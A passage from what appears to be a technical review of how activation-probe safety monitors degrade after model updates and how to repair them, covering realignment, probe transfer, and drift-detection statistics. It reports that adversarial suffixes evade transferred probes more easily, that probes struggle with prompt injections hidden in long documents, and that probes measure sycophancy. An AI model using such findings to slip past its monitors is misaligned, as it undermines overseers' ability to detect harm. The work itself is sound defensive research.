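The personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC after the update. With the best label-free map, they reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes returned to 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

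Duan also tried two kinds of map that should fail: a random rotation, and a map fitted on shuffled pairs, which matched each prompt's old activation with a different prompt's new one. Both made the probes much worse than leaving them unchanged, so the repairs depended on matching the same prompt in both models.

The count of 111 out of 111 relies on a lenient definition of repair. A case counted if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The recovered values for personal data and harmful requests are much better than this minimum and provide stronger evidence than the count.

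The test also can't show whether recalibration would have been enough, because Duan placed recalibration after realignment in the order of repairs and no case reached that step. Even if one had, recalibration could not have met this standard, since it doesn't change AUROC.

### Deciding which monitors to test first

A company with many monitors may not be able to revalidate all of them on the day of an update. Duan trained models to predict each probe's loss from facts available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the distance between the two classes of activations.

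The comparison was with lookup tables that predict the average loss in similar past cases. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two are in exactly the same order.

| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
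| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

When there was enough time to check 30% of the cases, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than the alternatives did.

The predictor helped least with an unfamiliar model, where its advantage fell short of the 0.05 margin that Duan had set in advance. Because the study included only two models, the predictor was trained on only one in that test. Its average error was also about 0.024 in AUROC, which is large compared with the median loss of 0.037 under LoRA. The predictions are useful for choosing which monitors to check first, but monitors with a low predicted loss still need to be checked. An operator would also need measured losses from past updates to train such a predictor.

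### Finding the rotation between two sets of activations

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment is a standard way to fit the map. It allows only rotations and reflections, which keep all lengths and angles the same. Let x_i be the old model's activation on anchor prompt i and y_i the new model's, after subtracting each model's average. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

Σ_i ‖Q y_i − x_i‖² = Σ_i ‖y_i‖² + Σ_i ‖x_i‖² − 2 Σ_i x_iᵀ Q y_i

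The first two sums don't depend on Q, because a rotation doesn't change the length of y_i. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing the last sum. Define M = Σ_i x_i y_iᵀ and write its singular value decomposition as M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s_k that are never negative. Then

Σ_i x_iᵀ Q y_i = tr(S UᵀQV) = Σ_k s_k (UᵀQV)_kk

No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so this sum is at most Σ_k s_k. It reaches that maximum when UᵀQV is the identity matrix, which gives

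Q = U Vᵀ

*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) uses the same solution to align a network with a modified copy, one layer at a time.

Suppose, for example, that an update rotates all activations by about 37°. Four anchor prompts have the old activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the new activations (1.6, 1.2), (−1.6, −1.2), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying each old activation, as a column, by its new activation, as a row, and adding the results gives a matrix M with rows (6.4, 4.8) and (−1.2, 1.6). The singular value decomposition of M gives U as the identity and singular values of 8 and 2, so Q has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

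The old probe has weights (0, 1), which means that its score is just the second coordinate.

| Prompt | Old activation | Old score | New activation | Score without realignment | Score after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (4, 1) | 1 | (2.6, 3.2) | 3.2 | 1 |
| Harmful | (1, 3) | 3 | (−1, 3) | 3 | 3 |

Without realignment, the benign prompt scores higher than the harmful one. This update was a pure rotation, so realignment restores both scores exactly. Real updates also change activations in other ways, so realignment restores the scores only partly.

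The operator doesn't have to rotate every activation while the model runs. Changing the probe once has the same effect:

w′ = Qᵀw, b′ = b + w·μ_old − w′·μ_new

Here μ_old and μ_new are the averages of the anchor activations in the two models. In the example, w′ is (−0.6, 0.8). *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the same correction for the constant. If the update had also moved every activation by (10, 0), leaving out this correction would make every realigned score 6 too low. The ranking would still be correct, but the old threshold could give wrong results.

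With 600 anchor prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations, the map covers at most 599 directions and loses any part of the probe outside them. The loss would be worse for a Mahalanobis baseline, because the map would discard at least 3,497 of the directions that the distance sums over. This is another reason to refit such a baseline instead of realigning it.

### Moving probes between different models

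Alpman and Altun tested Procrustes alignment on six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). They transferred probes from each model to the other five, giving 30 source-target pairs. As anchors, they used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The probes read activations at the last prompt token, about 60% of the way through the layers.

They measured how much of a probe's advantage over chance survived:

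share kept = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of native probe − 0.5)

A native probe is trained directly on the receiving model. The table gives the results for "mean-shift" probes, whose weights are the average activation of one class minus that of the other. The last 18 pairs all include Llama or OLMo.

| What the probe separates | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, other 18 pairs |
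|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe and alarming but safe prompts (XSTest) | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The 94% to 99.5% range that Alpman and Altun report comes from the top three rows, which they count as their core tasks about properties of the input. A high percentage can still mean poor performance if the native probe is weak, as on the mathematics problems, where its AUROC was only 0.79.

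The loss is also larger at a low false-positive rate. With the XSTest threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the transferred probes missed about 19% of unsafe prompts and the native probes missed 14%.

A newly fitted probe matched the transferred one with at most 4 labelled examples on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. An operator who can label 60 good examples may therefore do just as well by refitting, but still needs a larger labelled set to measure recall.

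#### The best probe to move may differ from the best probe to use

The usual logistic regression probe often does better than a mean-shift probe on the model it was trained on. After transfer, the mean-shift probe did better on XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.91 for logistic regression. Logistic regression gives weight to directions in which activations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that those directions matched less well between models.

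More training data can make a probe transfer less well. On TruthfulQA, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples for a probe that relied heavily on low-variance directions raised its AUROC on the model it was trained on from 0.83 to 0.89, but lowered its AUROC after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report similar results with a different map, ridge regression, which is a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, they moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models and kept 81 to 91% of the probes' above-chance AUROC. To move a probe this way, the operator has to fit a matrix R that takes the new model's activations to the old model's, then replace the probe's weights w with Rᵀw, because a matrix fitted in the other direction is not the inverse of R.

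Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, moved safety probes from Qwen2.5 7B to Mistral 7B. The toxicity probe's score fell from 0.976 to 0.926, but the jailbreak probe's fell from 0.974 to 0.669. One monitor transferring well between two models is therefore weak evidence that another will.

### Why maps that fit better can transfer worse

Of the six methods Alpman and Altun compared, Procrustes alignment was the worst at reproducing the anchor activations but the best at transferring probes. The others were ridge regression, a rotation of rescaled activations, and three nonlinear methods. The cosine similarity between mapped and actual activations was 0.60 for Procrustes and 0.66 to 0.71 for the others. Probes transferred with Procrustes had a typical AUROC of 0.878 over the four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the other methods. Procrustes still transferred probes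 best with 20,000 anchors.

Their explanation is that a flexible map reduces its average error by concentrating on the directions in which the anchors vary most. About 97% of the variance in the anchor activations lay in the top quarter of directions, but 20% of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the mathematics probe lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter of directions about seven times as much as the top quarter, whereas a rotation shrinks none of the directions it covers.

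To see the damage, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, one for topic with variance 100 and one for harm with variance 1. Harmful prompts are 3 higher on the harm coordinate. The probe's weights are (0.1, 1), so topic slightly affects its score. Ridge regression with a penalty of 4 multiplies each coordinate by v/(v + 4), where v is that coordinate's variance.

| | Rotation | Ridge regression |
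|---|---|---|
| Topic coordinate multiplied by | 1 | 0.96 |
| Harm coordinate multiplied by | 1 | 0.20 |
| Difference between class averages | 3 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The ridge map preserves nearly all the variance in the activations because nearly all of that variance comes from topic. It loses most of the harm signal but leaves the unwanted topic signal almost intact. An operator should therefore choose between maps by how well the probes work afterwards, rather than by the maps' error on the anchors.

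### Choosing anchor prompts

Varied anchors helped more than a larger number of similar ones. Alpman and Altun trained probes on one collection of prompt injections and tested them on another that was worded differently.

| Anchor prompts | AUROC on the new prompt injections |
|---|---|
| 600 SQuAD sentences | 0.781 |
| 5,000 SQuAD sentences | 0.849 |
| 600 prompts mixing prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages | 0.887 |
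| Up to 600 unlabelled prompts from the test's own domain | 0.914 |

On the four main tasks, anchors from the mixture did no better than anchors from SQuAD, while anchors from each task's own domain raised the typical AUROC from 0.878 to 0.902. Much of that gain came from TruthfulQA, where the anchors also shared the test's template, which may have helped. Recent traffic is a natural source of such anchors if customers' contracts allow the operator to run it through two models.

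Operators with several older models can also rotate each model's probe into the new model's coordinates and average the results. This closed 38 to 46% of the remaining gap to a native probe on the three tasks with room to improve. Adding a second family of models helped more than adding a third.

After repeated updates, an operator could map version 3 directly to version 1 or chain two maps, from version 3 to version 2 and from version 2 to version 1. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a chain of two maps typically kept 96% or more of the direct map's above-chance AUROC, but the worst chain kept only 47%. It is safer to store the original model's activations on the anchor prompts and map each new version directly to them.

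### Where transfer weakened

Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict sycophancy, meaning whether a model would change its answer to match the user's stated opinion. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 on the model they were trained on to 0.62 after transfer, while the AUROC of mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

Part of the problem is that the correct label can depend on the model. Whether a prompt asks for malware is the same for every model, but one model may give in to a user where another does not. When the user's opinion contradicted both models' answers, two models had the same label only 70% of the time. This disagreement caused almost all of the mean-shift probes' loss on those prompts. Over all prompts, though, 69% of the loss came from the probe's direction rather than from differing labels. The test covered 32 claims and four models.

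A better map can't solve the labelling problem. The operator has to observe the new model's behaviour and label it afresh.

The probes also did poorly on long documents. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in documents of about 4,000 tokens, transferred probes trained on short prompts had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76. Native probes trained on short prompts reached only 0.77, so the alignment caused little of the loss. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84. The researchers didn't establish why the probes failed, but the Gemini study found the same weakness in probes that hadn't been transferred between models.

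Transferred probes were also easier to evade. When an attacker had 20 attempts to find a suffix that lowered the probe's score, a transferred probe caught 50% of prompt injections at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 83% for a native probe. Combining four layers raised the transferred probe's detection rate to 64%.

### Relative representations

A relative representation describes an input by its distance from each anchor, which avoids fitting a map. An input's distances to the same anchors can be similar in two models even if the models' coordinates are completely different.

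Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector g(x). For anchors a_1 to a_k, they then compute the angles

r_i(x) = arccos[ g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) ]

For Llama 3.1 8B, g(x) contains 131,072 numbers, but the representation has only 300, one for each of 300 anchors. A model with a different width or number of layers also produces 300 numbers, so the same probe can take either model's representation as input.

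A rotation leaves every angle unchanged. In the earlier example, the harmful prompt is 71.6° from the anchor (2, 0) both before and after the update. But adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles. The operator also has to train the probe on these angles from the start, because they can't convert an ordinary probe later.

#### Results between models

Before each transfer, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probe had worked best on the other available models. They compared the transferred probe with one trained on the same kind of angles in the receiving model.

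| What the probe predicts | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|
| The model's own choice of answer to a quiz question | 99.1% |
| The correct answer to the question | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether a mathematics solution will turn out correct | 88.1% |

These are averages, and some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes for the correctness of mathematics solutions had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so its activations did contain the information. The researchers suggest that the transfer may have failed because the model sends each token through only some of its components, but they couldn't separate this from other differences. Quiz probes transferred well to the same model, with an AUROC of 0.944 for the correct answer, so an operator can't assume that if one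 monitor works on a new model, another will too.

#### Results after fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos also trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the range of average drops in AUROC across four kinds of fine-tuning.

| Probe | Loss on the 3B model | Loss on the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations, one layer at a time | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
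| Angles, one layer at a time | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Angles, six layers together | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

The six-layer angles lost the least, but the middle row suggests that using angles doesn't fully explain this. On the 7B model, angles from one layer were less stable than ordinary activations in most settings. Combining layers may account for much of the benefit, but the comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together.

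The top row also gives reason for caution about relying on Duan's most stable monitor, the refusal probe. That probe was also trained on XSTest, and ordinary probes in that row lost 0.05 or more in most settings.

After fine-tuning, the operator can measure angles to the anchors' old activations or recompute those activations with the new model. Recomputing them did not reliably improve the six-layer probe and sometimes made its losses larger, so keeping the old activations is the better default for a fine-tuned model. For an entirely different model, the operator has to recompute them because its activations use other coordinates.

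#### Why the November comparison found the method weaker

A month later, Alpman and Altun tested this method on their own four tasks. With logistic probes for both methods, its typical AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.820 for Procrustes alignment. It also needed 148 megabytes of stored anchor activations and access to every layer, while a Procrustes probe needs about 7 kilobytes and one layer. Probes trained and tested on the same model performed well using the angles, which suggests that the researchers had implemented the method correctly.

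The choice of anchors may explain some of the difference. Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the training data of the task being monitored, whereas the comparison used SQuAD sentences for every task. Procrustes alignment also performed worse on some tasks because of the SQuAD anchors, and a method that describes an input only by its distance from the anchors may depend on them even more. The November results suggest that Procrustes is the better choice for an operator who has only general text, but they don't show which method is better when the anchors come from the monitored traffic.

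### Can realignment hide a real change?

Realigning the new model's activations to match the old model's could conceal a change the operator needs to know about. Suppose the old model represents harmless requests at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (3, 0), and refuses anything with a high first coordinate. After fine-tuning, harmful requests are at (0, 3) and the model answers them. Rotating the new activations by 90° returns harmful requests to (3, 0), so the old probe again separates them perfectly from harmless ones, even though the model still answers them.

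This is a successful repair for a monitor that only has to recognize harmful requests, but the monitor would mislead an operator who took a high score to mean that the model would refuse. The difference matters in practice for Duan's personal-data probes. Realignment restored their old AUROC even though some of the fine-tuning had taught the models to remove personal data from text. The restored AUROC shows that the models could still recognize personal data, but it doesn't measure how they handled it.

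Another argument for Procrustes is that a rotation preserves distances, so it can't hide every change an update makes. If an update makes a model represent real people and fictional characters almost identically, as might happen after the training on invented documents that Nutter and colleagues studied, no rotation will separate them. A more flexible map can stretch the small remaining difference until the old scores return.

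Held-out prompts can reveal some hidden changes. The operator fits the map on part of the anchors and calculates the relative error on the rest:

e = Σ_i ‖Q y_i − x_i‖² / Σ_i ‖x_i‖²

The error on the anchors used for fitting is uninformative, because an unrestricted linear map from 4,096 dimensions can usually reproduce 600 anchors perfectly, even if the pairs are shuffled. The held-out error is also hard to judge by itself. Between different models, Alpman and Altun's figures correspond to an e of about 0.82 with 600 anchors, although the probes transferred well. Comparing e across groups of prompts is more informative. If e is 0.1 for code, translation and general questions but 0.5 for questions about medicine, the update probably changed the model's states on medical questions in a way that a single rotation doesn't describe.

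Anchors from the monitored domain can improve a repair, but they also let the map absorb a change in that domain, which can hide the change from this check. One precaution is to fit one map on neutral text and another on domain text, then compare their scores on the same held-out harmful prompts. A large disagreement would be a reason to investigate before relying on either map. This suggestion is based on how the maps work, and none of these studies tested it.

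Lee and Kondor propose another warning sign. They build the map only from directions that an existing set of probes can read, then calculate how much of a new probe lies within those directions. A low share means that the set doesn't cover the new probe, but the probe may still transfer well with an ordinary full map. About a quarter of the 21 properties they tested had a share below 5% and still transferred well to all three receiving models this way.

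These checks don't replace a test of behaviour. The operator should give both versions of the model the same held-out prompts and compare their answers with the realigned scores. If the scores match the old ones but the refusal rate has dropped from 95% to 60%, the monitor may be working, but it doesn't measure what changed in the model.

### Choosing a repair

| Situation after the update | What to do | Data needed |
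|---|---|---|
| AUROC, recall and false-positive rate are close to their old values | Keep the monitor | Labelled test set |
| Ranking is intact but the false-positive rate has changed | Recalibrate | Benign inputs, about 100,000 for a 0.1% rate |
| Ranking is worse and the old labelled prompts are available | Refit the probe, then recalibrate | Old training prompts, if the labels describe the prompts |
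| Ranking is worse and the training prompts are gone | Realign with Procrustes, then recalibrate | At least several hundred varied prompts run through both versions |
| The new model comes from another family and there are no labels for training | Transfer mean-shift probes, from several models if possible, then recalibrate | Anchor prompts run through every model involved |
| The monitor predicts the model's own behaviour | Refit the probe, then recalibrate | New labels from the new model's behaviour |
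| The monitor is an unsupervised baseline | Refit the baseline, then recalibrate | Reference sample and separate benign inputs |
| Realigned scores look normal but behaviour has changed | Investigate before relying on the monitor | The same held-out prompts answered by both versions |
| There are no labelled cases for testing | Use the monitor only alongside other safeguards | Labelled harmful examples, as soon as possible |

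## Detecting drift and deciding when to recalibrate

Operators need a way to detect when a monitor needs repair. New releases are easy to notice, but a server update may change a model's activations without anyone telling the monitoring team, and users' requests can change without warning.

### Separating a changed model from changed traffic

Replay means sending the same stored prompts to the model at regular intervals and comparing the activations with earlier ones. Any shift larger than numerical noise must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it. Comparing activations from live traffic with the baseline covers everything users send, but a shift can then come from the traffic, the model or both.

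| Replayed prompts | Live traffic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | No shift | Nothing large enough to detect has changed |
| No shift | Shift | The traffic has changed |
| Shift | Shift | The model or its servers have changed, and the traffic may have too |
| Shift | No shift | The change affects few live requests, or a change in traffic cancels it out |

In the third case, the operator can measure each part by running recent traffic through a saved copy of the old model. Let A(model, traffic) be the average monitor score. Then

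A(new, new) − A(old, old) = [A(new, new) − A(old, new)] + [A(old, new) − A(old, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the model and the second is the effect of the traffic. If the average was 1.0 at launch and is now 1.8, and the old model gives 1.3 on recent traffic, the model accounts for 0.5 of the rise and the traffic for 0.3.

Replaying stored prompts can reveal only changes that affect the model's internal states on those prompts. If a fine-tune alters how the model handles medical questions and the stored set contains none, the replay may look normal. The set should therefore include prompts from every task and language that the monitor covers.

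### Testing a replay against numerical noise

The same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same numbers, because the result depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing, and successive requests may go to different processors. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) handle this noise with a permutation test. They send a one-letter prompt, "x", several times on each of two occasions and record the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference in log probability between the two occasions.

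The test then shuffles the readings between the two occasions and recalculates the difference many times. Suppose four replays gave 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 last week and four gave 2.3, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.5 today. The averages differ by 0.4. There are 70 ways to divide eight readings into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same one with the groups swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%.

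Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 modified versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.915, and it could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA changes were harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues used output probabilities, but an operator with access to activations can run the same test on the distance between average activation vectors.

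Such a sensitive test will also detect changes that don't matter. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change on commercial services only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) found that some changes in internal representations are small, with 8-bit quantization causing a drift of 0.74% on its measure of geometric stability and 4-bit quantization causing 3.6%.

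Replay can also track particular directions in the activations. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nghiem and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks a model's activations along directions associated with traits during fine-tuning. They built it on four kinds of training data, and it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three others. However, it detected drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so it gave little advance warning.

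### Two-sample tests on live traffic

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs plausibly come from the same distribution. Testing thousands of activation coordinates at once takes a lot of data, so it helps to reduce them to a few numbers first. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting changes in datasets and got the best results by using a pre-trained classifier for this reduction. It did not test language-model activations, but a monitor's probe scores are a natural equivalent of the classifier's outputs.

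The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of scores by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = max_s |F_reference(s) − F_live(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of reference scores are below 2 but only 80% of live scores are, D is at least 0.10. With 1,000 scores in each set, a D above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. Testing 20 probe scores together requires a stricter level for each, here 0.25% (5% divided by 20).

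This test is poor at detecting changes confined to the highest scores, which matter most for false alarms. If the share of benign inputs above the alarm threshold rises from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes, D is only 0.02, and the test needs about 9,200 scores in each set to detect it. Counting alarms takes far fewer inputs, because 1,000 benign inputs would produce about 30 alarms instead of 10.

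#### Unequal sample sizes

*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an easy mistake in setting the limit for a drift test that compares the average position of 100 recent cases with that of 500 reference cases. The mistake is to split the reference cases into halves of 250 and base the limit on how far apart their averages usually are. With that limit, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of about 90%.

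The average of 100 cases is noisier than the average of 250. If v is the variance of one case, the squared distance between the halves is on average proportional to v(1/250 + 1/250) = 0.008v, while the real comparison gives v(1/100 + 1/500) = 0.012v. In one dimension, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to only about 11%. With 100 independent directions, the total distance varies much less relative to its average, so the rate would rise to about 89%. Simulating the limit with samples of 100 and 500, the sizes used in the real comparison, corrects this.

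#### A test on hidden states

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors a language model that chooses between options. It averages the final-layer activations over the text describing the situation and measures the nearest-neighbour distance from a reference sample. It leaves out the text of the options so that changing them doesn't affect the distance. It also runs change detectors, including a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on the stream of decisions. It sets every alarm threshold by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm.

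### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A small shift may never produce one extreme reading, but it will make many readings slightly high. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up these small excesses:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The running sum C adds z_t − k at each step and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. z_t is the latest reading in standard deviations from normal, and k is an allowance that cancels ordinary variation. The operator raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, readings of 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.1 give sums of 0, 0.7, 1.1, 2.2 and 2.8. Detecting a downward shift requires a second sum that uses −z_t in place of z_t.

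If readings are independent and normally distributed, the average number of readings before an alarm is approximately

N = [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the size of the shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166. When Δ is zero, N equals b². The table uses k = 0.5 and one reading an hour.

| Limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
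| 5 | 938 hours (39 days) | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 8 | 19,100 hours (2.2 years) | 16 hours | 84 hours |

Raising the limit from 5 to 8 makes false alarms 20 times rarer but adds only about six hours to the time it takes to detect the larger shift. A rule applied to each reading separately would need a limit of 3.07 standard deviations to have one false alarm every 938 hours, and would take 52 hours on average to detect the same shift.

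These figures describe hourly readings, which can be averages over many requests. An average of 10,000 independent requests has a standard deviation 100 times smaller than a single score's. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations in individual scores would therefore move the reading by 2 of its own standard deviations, but would raise a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.05%. To avoid alarms over shifts this small, the operator can set k to half the smallest shift worth acting on. Traffic also varies with the time of day, so the operator needs to compare each reading with the same hour in earlier weeks.

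### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone decides in advance how much data to collect and then tests it once. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that checking every day at the 5% level will almost certainly cause a false alarm within a year. If the checks are independent, the expected number of false alarms in a year is about 18.

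Betting-based tests avoid this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the data has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. The gambler can't expect to make money while nothing changes, so a large gain is evidence of a change. If the data hasn't changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, however often anyone checks.

For example, take a p-value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. A bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise, so the average multiplier is 1. After a change, suppose 80% of p-values fall below 0.5. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth then grows by

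0.8 × ln 1.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.186

per observation, and $1 becomes $20 after about 16 observations.

Nobody knows when a change will begin, so Farran divides the starting money among all possible starting times, giving the bet that begins at observation t a share of 1/[t(t + 1)]. Dividing the money this way keeps the guarantee but slows detection after a long quiet period. A bet that starts at observation 1,000 receives about a millionth of the money and would need about 90 observations to reach $20 by itself. Farran's test also compares each observation with all earlier ones, so the signal fades as the earlier observations come to include data from after the change. He tested the method on simulated predictions with known outcomes.

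Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler learn what to bet on. A classifier studies past data and produces a function f that should be higher after a change. For each new observation X_t, the return is f(X_t) minus the average of f over a calibration sample. The evidence then grows by

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) (1 + λ r_t)

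where r_t is the return and λ is the size of the bet. The classifier must not see the calibration sample, or the comparison would no longer be fair.

If the alarm is set at M = 1,000, λ is 0.5 and every return is 0.4, the alarm goes off after 29 observations. With a large enough calibration sample, the average time to a false alarm at this setting is at least 1,000 observations. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 30 calibration examples were enough. Farran instead limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. An average interval is easier to plan around for a service that runs for years and restarts the test after each alarm.

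They also tested the method on a real update to an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. The adaptive tests detected the update faster than tests that always checked for the same kind of change. One version also generated a description of the difference: after the update, clinicians less often had to restructure notes or remove unnecessary material. The data were embeddings (numerical summaries) of text and images, not the activations of the monitored model.

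### Detectors that failed on other models

Drift detectors need tuning too, and the settings may not carry over to another model. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn conversations that required a model to track changing facts, such as the stock in several warehouses. For each model, the questions became harder at scheduled points in 18 conversations and stayed equally hard throughout 12 others. Şenol gave the model a correct summary of the facts at every turn so that earlier mistakes wouldn't affect the results.

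Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

| Rule | Llama: changes detected | Llama: false alarms | Gemma: changes detected | Gemma: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the accuracy of answers | 6 of 18 | – | 1 of 18 | – |
| Threshold on the coherence of reasoning | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The coherence rule detected more changes but raised false alarms in a quarter to half of the conversations where the difficulty never changed. A later version of CUSUM, again tuned on GPT-4o-mini, raised no false alarms on accuracy with that model but raised them in 3 of 12 such conversations with Llama.

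Part of the problem is that one conversation contains little data. Let p₀ be the normal accuracy, p₁ the accuracy after a drop, and n the number of answers in the latest window. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the drop 80% of the time only if the drop is at least

[1.64 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √n

With normal accuracy of 80% and 20 answers, this is about 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers it to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. The real drops were between 10 and 30 points. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change on both models. However, only two pooled streams had no change, so there was little data for measuring false alarms.

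In a separate test where the models were given the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, and the drop began before any detector had collected a normal reference period. On GPT-4o-mini, the similarity of repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell, so an alarm for falling consistency would have missed the drop.

These tests measured answer quality, and activation-based detectors might do better or worse. The next table shows how little of the evidence comes from activations.

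| Method | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Permutation test (Chauvin and colleagues) | Output probabilities |
| Two-sample tests (Rabanser and colleagues) | Datasets for ordinary classifiers |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (*SHIFT-JEV*) | Final-layer activations |
| Betting with a learned direction (Zhou and colleagues) | Text and image embeddings |
| Betting on p-values (Farran) | Predictions with known outcomes |
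| CUSUM (Şenol) | Quality of answers |

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring should start from observable interactions and treat internal states as an optional addition, because internal states are specific to each model and often inaccessible. This is a good reason to track overall reliability from outputs. But an activation monitor's own scores still need checking, since they can shift even if the answers stay the same.

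### How often served models change

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial model endpoints (addresses through which customers use a model) every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied by provider. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 combined years. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable.

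The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes. Neither gave details, but one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The strict reporting rule probably missed small changes.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which two tokens were almost equally likely to come next, so that even a tiny change in the model could change which one it produced. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The period was short and most of the endpoints were cheap, so this rate may not be typical.

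An operator who controls the weights will know about deliberate model changes, but not necessarily about serving problems. According to the same paper, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault affects a random 16% of requests, one replayed prompt will usually miss it, while ten have an 83% chance of hitting it at least once. The replay set should go through every type of server that handles live traffic.

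### Calendar schedules and event triggers

Xie and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) both describe events that should lead to recalibration, but neither gives an interval that any laboratory uses. OpenAI tunes activation classifiers separately for each model, so a new model is one such event.

| Trigger | First check |
|---|---|
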